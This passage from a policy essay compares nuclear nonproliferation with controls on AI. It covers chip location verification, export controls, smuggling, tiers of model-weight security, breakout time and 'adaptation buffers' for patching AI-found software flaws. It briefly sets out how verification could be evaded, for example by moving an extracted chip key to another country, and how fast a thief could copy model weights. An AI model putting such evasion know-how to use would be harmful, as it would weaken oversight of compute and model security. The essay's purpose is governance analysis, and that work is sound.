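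A reply after 30 milliseconds proves much less. The chip might be 3,000 kilometers away in China, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection. Internet traffic often takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometers, although the cities are only about 7,500 kilometers apart. Several landmarks together can narrow down the location. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) achieved an accuracy of 100 kilometers over much of its test area, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that the method will typically show only which country a chip is in.

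A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Regulators can therefore set a time limit and investigate any chip that misses it. They would need landmarks close to the data centers so that honest owners don't fail the test. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), fewer than 500 landmarks are needed for good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, less than the price of five racks of B300s on China's black market.

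The method still has several weaknesses:

- Near a border, the differences in time are too small. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, about 100 kilometers apart, which a signal covers in half a millisecond.
- Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and put it in a device in Malaysia, which could then answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their method was up to 100% accurate, but only in small tests.
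- A chip in a shipping crate can't answer, and a smuggler may never connect it to the internet. Its silence tells a regulator something only if a register shows that the chip should be answering.
- A chip in Malaysia passes the test no matter who is renting it.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, equal to about 3% of the GB200s and GB300s alone that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

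The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the checks were feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November senators were considering whether to add the bill to the annual defense act.

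### Supplier groups and allied chip controls

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China and Russia. The members agree on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, so that the buyer can't simply go to the next supplier.

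Chip controls need fewer participants because few countries make chipmaking machines, processors or memory. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of the machines since 2023, largely in line with American policy.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even rivals, mostly share an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Allied chip controls, by contrast, are aimed at China, which has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain and could then sell chips to countries the allies refuse to supply. The allies also lose more business from their controls than most nuclear suppliers do from theirs.

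China is beginning to act as a supplier with its own export controls. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already released as open source and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China and the United States could in principle agree to refuse the same dangerous customers, as nuclear suppliers do. But as long as Chinese companies keep publishing strong models, such an agreement would restrict hardware much more than weights.

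### Interdiction and chip smuggling

Governments also try to intercept nuclear shipments. In October 2003 Germany and Italy, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted the ship *BBC China* and found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons program, though sanctions and secret negotiations also played a part.

The case shows why one seizure can matter so much in the nuclear field. A centrifuge plant needs many specialized parts, and a state that loses a shipment may have no other source. By contrast, when a chip smuggler loses 1,000 chips, the rest still work.

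Chips are also harder to spot in transit than nuclear material. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and looks much like any other server. The four servers that can hold the invented model would fit in a van. Customs officers have to rely on documents, tips and odd trade patterns, because radiation detectors can't detect chips.

Investigators do not know how much smuggling they miss, as the widely differing estimates for China show. Most enforcement so far has come after the chips arrived, as in the Super Micro prosecution. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its export blacklist (박, 2026, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*). Such cases make smuggling riskier and more expensive, which hinders someone who needs 200,000 chips far more than someone who needs 32.

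### Guarding plutonium and guarding weights

A plutonium store has fences, armed guards and rules against anyone working there alone. Radiation detectors at the exits can catch an employee who tries to carry plutonium out. International recommendations call for the strictest protection for 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These thresholds are well below a significant quantity because a thief could combine material from several small thefts.

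The five security levels in RAND's study of model weights classify protection by the attackers it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking services in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable of these services in their top-priority operations |

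OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below level 3, according to the assessments mentioned earlier. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Model weights are harder to guard than nuclear material. A developer can't lock them in a vault and still earn money from them, because they have to be in the memory of every group of chips that serves customers. A thief who copies them also leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

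A developer can make a large model file slow to steal by limiting how much data leaves its servers. A service that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out about 35 gigabytes of text a day. If the equipment around its servers capped outgoing data at that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would need almost six months to copy the invented model's 6 terabytes, or six weeks for the smaller 4-bit version. The developer might notice the theft in that time, and the model would be getting older. A more popular service sends out more text, so it would need a higher limit, which would protect it less.

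After a leak, the comparison with physical protection no longer works, because police can recover stolen plutonium but nobody can recall a file.

### Fuel in exchange for inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, they keep the right to nuclear power and can get help with it. The IAEA owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that has held its full stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019. A state that can't buy fuel because of a political dispute can turn to the bank, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant.

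The AI counterpart would be supervised access to compute. A country could get as much compute as its hospitals, universities and companies needed if it let inspectors count the chips and agreed not to train models above a certain size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal for an international body that would provide access to AI, with the fuel bank as one of its precedents. No such body exists, and the nearest thing is the American program for approved data centers, which offers easier access to chips in return for regular reports.

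A cloud company can enforce such a bargain more quickly than a fuel supplier. It can cut off a customer within minutes, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has. But a customer can also misuse chips more quickly than reactor fuel. It can switch a chip from hospital work to a forbidden job immediately, while low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further work, which the IAEA expects to take 3 to 12 months.

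The buyer also has to trust the supplier. In June 2026, one order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere. A foreign government might therefore prefer to own its chips, or to rely on an international body rather than one country. A fair bargain could still appeal to a middle-sized state that wants more compute than it can buy, but not to a terrorist group, which would never accept inspectors.

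### Customer checks by cloud companies

An exporter of nuclear equipment has to find out who will use it and for what, and government officials may visit the buyer afterward. Banks run similar "know your customer" checks on a new customer's identity and source of money.

Companies that sell or rent chips have begun to do the same, sometimes unwillingly. The American licenses for H200 sales to China required customer checks meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions by February and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it "must live with" them.

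Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to search company records for hidden owners in high-risk cases, and outside auditors to review the checks. They rate both measures as moderately effective. Auditors could also compare the amount of compute a customer rents with its stated business and flag mismatches, such as a small advertising agency that rents 5,000 chips.

Small orders are much harder to judge. Suppose cloud companies receive a million orders a year for 8 to 32 chips, and ten of them come from people planning serious harm. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would also produce about 10,000 false warnings. If there were only 2,000 orders a year for more than 600 chips, the same check would produce about 20 false warnings, which investigators could easily follow up.

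These numbers are invented, but real small orders are also numerous and almost all harmless. To catch the dangerous ones, a company would probably have to look at what its customers are computing, and many customers would object. Checking identities and payments might still deter a careless individual, but a well-organized group could use a front company, as chip smugglers already do.

### Whether AI has a breakout time

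Breakout time is the shortest time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It depends mainly on how many centrifuges the state has and how far it has already enriched its uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both so that breakout time would stay at about a year, long enough for other governments to respond.

Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a diversion in time. An older IAEA text on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets a goal of detecting one within a month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

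A similar calculation for AI is easy to write down:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second)

A middle-sized state with 100,000 linked H100-equivalents could train the hypothetical model in 17 days, as mentioned earlier. If training methods became three times as efficient within a year, the same chips could then train an equally good model in less than six days. Monthly inspections, which are frequent enough for plutonium, could miss the entire training run. This supports the case for continuous monitoring of large data centers.

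The harder problem is defining the endpoint of breakout time for AI. Governments know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but they have not agreed on how capable a model must be to count as equally dangerous. A treaty could set a limit on training compute so that breakout time could be calculated, but governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. Someone who already has a dangerous model's leaked weights needs no training run, so their breakout time is only the few days it takes to rent chips and get the model working.

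The comparison works best for a state that has few chips and can't import more. Its breakout time is the number of years it would need to build its own lithography machines, chip factories and memory plants. Other governments could see the factories being built and would have years to respond, unless the state smuggled in enough chips.

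## Limiting spread or using the delay to prepare

Most chokepoints only delay an actor, so their value depends on what governments do with the extra time. US policymakers have never settled how to use that time, even for the export controls on chips. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. She thinks people could support a policy that hurt China without having a clearer aim because hostility to China was one of the few things they could agree on.

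Whether a delay is long enough depends on its goal. Three extra months are enough to give software companies the ten weeks they need to repair their programs, but not to keep a capability from terrorists forever.

### A lasting barrier against rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats nonproliferation as a lasting aim. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superpowers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They consider terrorists and small pariah states less predictable, so governments have to limit what these actors can do.

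*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a combination of chip controls, secure weights and safeguards on AI services, but it does not try to keep weights from China. It argues that stopping the best state hackers would take years and force companies to dismiss many of their researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The plan therefore aims only for security that can stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons.

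The plan needs China's help, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to help out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, since neither country wanted terrorists to get them. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue discuss whether their countries could coordinate in a similar way against misuse of AI by non-state groups. But Chinese companies would lose users if they stopped publishing their best models, whereas Russia lost nothing useful by locking up its uranium.

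Suppose weight security stops 90% of the attackers who want their own copy of a model, and chip controls stop half of the rest. Then 5% of the attackers succeed. If somebody publishes the weights, only the chip controls still apply, and 50% succeed.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), objects that the plan tries to limit the spread of a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to build every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective.

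A lasting barrier might be possible if models stopped shrinking, as Kembery thinks they may, while a dangerous capability still required a room full of chips. It is already too late for such a barrier for some capabilities, such as writing exploits for Firefox.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

The AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear model. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry and companies profit from spreading it. The article also argues that even a crude first bomb transforms a state's position, while the benefits of AI grow gradually as models improve. It points out that governments don't regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons, even though having more physics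 graduates makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction.

It instead favors relying on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for particular products and activities. This approach suits companies and most states. An airline, for example, obeys its regulator because it wants to keep flying, but such standards do little to stop criminals.

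The point about gradual benefits is also weaker for misuse. A slightly better model gives an army a slight advantage, but it could be enough to let a novice make a pathogen. In 2025, the article called it uncertain whether AI helps unskilled people in this way. The laboratory trials have not fully resolved that uncertainty, but the risk from AI-written exploits is now real.

The article's claim that AI has no controllable input like plutonium is too strong as long as ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The article acknowledges that chipmaking is concentrated but expects this to be temporary. It accepts that export controls provide "a window of time" and says the question is how to use it, for example to extend a technological lead or win more of the market.

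### Adaptation buffers

Other researchers would use the delay to build defenses. Sastry and colleagues describe control over compute as a way to influence which AI systems get built, "when, and by whom". They expect a growing number of risky capabilities to become possible on hardware that governments can't control. They therefore argue that society should use the more powerful chips it can control to prepare defenses in time.

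Pilz and colleagues call the time between a large developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period". They want developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they find with governments during this period. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on limits alone, because limits become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI and because they block helpful uses along with harmful ones.

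Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that terrorists will probably try to use advanced AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But the buffer gives governments time to prepare, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could teach power and water companies about the coming attacks, build the best models into security software, and plan how to recover from a successful attack. Against pathogens, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

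Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, or by forecasting it earlier and starting to prepare sooner. Toner therefore supports some limits on spread, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Toner also thinks chip export controls are much more realistic for limiting who can train frontier models than for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

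The main objection, which Toner concedes, is that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. There would then be almost no buffer. Toner also doubts that adaptation would help much if people lost control of an AI smarter than they are.

Some threats may have no defense. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favor attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them. The argument for a lasting barrier is strongest for these threats, because without a defense, a delay only postpones the harm.

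### When a delay is long enough

Two simple formulas show whether defenders have enough time:

buffer = warning before the frontier reaches the capability + lag until an open-weight model matches it

time exposed = time the defense takes − buffer

If the second result is zero or less, defenders finish in time. As an invented example, suppose a frontier model becomes able to break into both web browsers and hospital networks, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. Six months is close to the lag in hacking that AISI and Barry measured. A browser company needs three months to repair its program and update its users. Hospitals need 18 months because they have to test every update and replace machines that can't be updated.

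| Situation | Buffer | Defense takes | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Hospitals | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Hospitals, controls add 3 months | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Hospitals, with a year's warning | 18 months | 18 months | None |
| Hospitals, model leaks on its release day | None | 18 months | 18 months |
| Hospitals start only when the open-weight model appears | 6 months, unused | 18 months | 18 months |

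Three extra months of control make no difference to the browser's users, who were already safe. They shorten the hospitals' exposure by three months if the hospitals use the time to prepare. If the hospitals wait to prepare until the open-weight model appears, their exposure starts three months later but lasts just as long.

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026. It kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let about 50 partners use it to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148.

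Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, were much slower. Anthropic counts the flaws its models have found in such software and the repairs it knows of. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the later version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
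|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |

In those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and made about three repairs a day. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 flaws would take almost four years to fix, even if no new reports arrived. To finish in six months, they would have to work nearly eight times as fast. They had less time than that, because by September Anthropic had judged GLM-5.3's hacking abilities comparable to those of its Mythos models.

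The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic misses some repairs, many of the flaws are minor, and more than half of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. But a repair protects only people who install it, and more flaws are still to come. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

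Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. That average almost certainly leaves out flaws still waiting for repair, since open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. Companies using another Claude model on their own code had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They can change their code immediately and pay people to do it. Paying open-source maintainers might therefore reduce the exposure more than another month of delay would.

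New buffers also begin before the old ones end. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. According to AISI, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will complete it by mid-2027, when maintainers may still be repairing flaws from 2026.

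### Why most states never built the bomb

Nuclear weapons spread much less than experts once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though about two dozen others have kept some of the technology needed to build them.

Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant program on nuclear risk, argues in the magazine Asterisk that few states have nuclear weapons mostly because the others chose not to build them. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among a dozen states that seriously considered or pursued a bomb from the 1950s on. Export controls and inspections made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and states that tried risked sanctions or air strikes. Alliances made a bomb less useful, because the United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without one. Robichaud thinks the norm against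 acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more.

Controls alone could not stop a determined state. Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite their modest means. Controls were therefore only one reason the weapons did not spread further, and their share is hard to estimate because they and the other pressures reinforced one another.

Controls on AI would get much less help from governments' restraint than nuclear controls have. Most governments can do without a nuclear weapon, but hardly any want to do without AI, which they hope will improve their economies, hospitals and armies. An ally's promise of protection can't replace those benefits. Terrorists are a different case, because a lack of nuclear material has held them back more than restraint has.

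States and companies might still agree to narrower limits, such as not publishing a model that can help someone make a pathogen. They would be giving up far less than if they gave up AI. Moonshot AI has already tried something similar with hacking skills.

Asterisk also suggests that rules can start weak and improve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had poor verification at first, and France and China stayed out. Governments strengthened the system over about three decades, after shocks such as India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. AI rules could improve in the same way, but governments can't wait three decades for similar shocks, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

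### What controls cost

Sellers lose business under chip controls. Orders were delayed and canceled after the November rule on rented chips, for example. Sellers also often argue that China will supply any customer the United States refuses. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner said companies use this argument to support selling hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, and she agreed with Wiblin that China can't make the chips. That is a good reply for an order of this size, since Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia, but it will weaken if Chinese production grows.

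The burden also spreads to ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that a limit high enough to cover only the largest users today could cover much of the AI industry as demand for compute grows. Lowering the limit each year to keep up with better training methods would affect even more people.

Controls also concentrate power. Large companies may persuade officials to write rules that keep out their competitors. If officials can switch off chips remotely, a hacker might learn to do so too. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, reviewing every control at least once a year, and letting courts examine the decisions.

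In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would keep expanding their powers. If chip controls delay the spread of AI by only a few months, officials who want to stop it will next have to restrict open-weight models and require licenses for new models. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger reasons for a measure that acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider chip export controls fairly modest by this standard. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later lifted most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

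Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to make society more resilient, but they admit that the US government has done little toward this. Resilience takes money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They also admit that early internet users suffered serious attacks, some by 15-year-olds, before defenses improved. Society could recover and learn from those attacks, but it might not be able to after the release of a deadly pathogen, so preemptive restrictions on AI that could help create one are easier to justify.

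Finally, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Outsiders cannot check a finding until Anthropic releases the details, but it now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that they can later confirm it did not change those details.

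Researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and AISI lists safety research among the benefits of such models. If governments delay publication by six months, independent researchers must wait six months longer to study a model this way. Under a permanent ban, they could study the most capable models only on the developers' terms.
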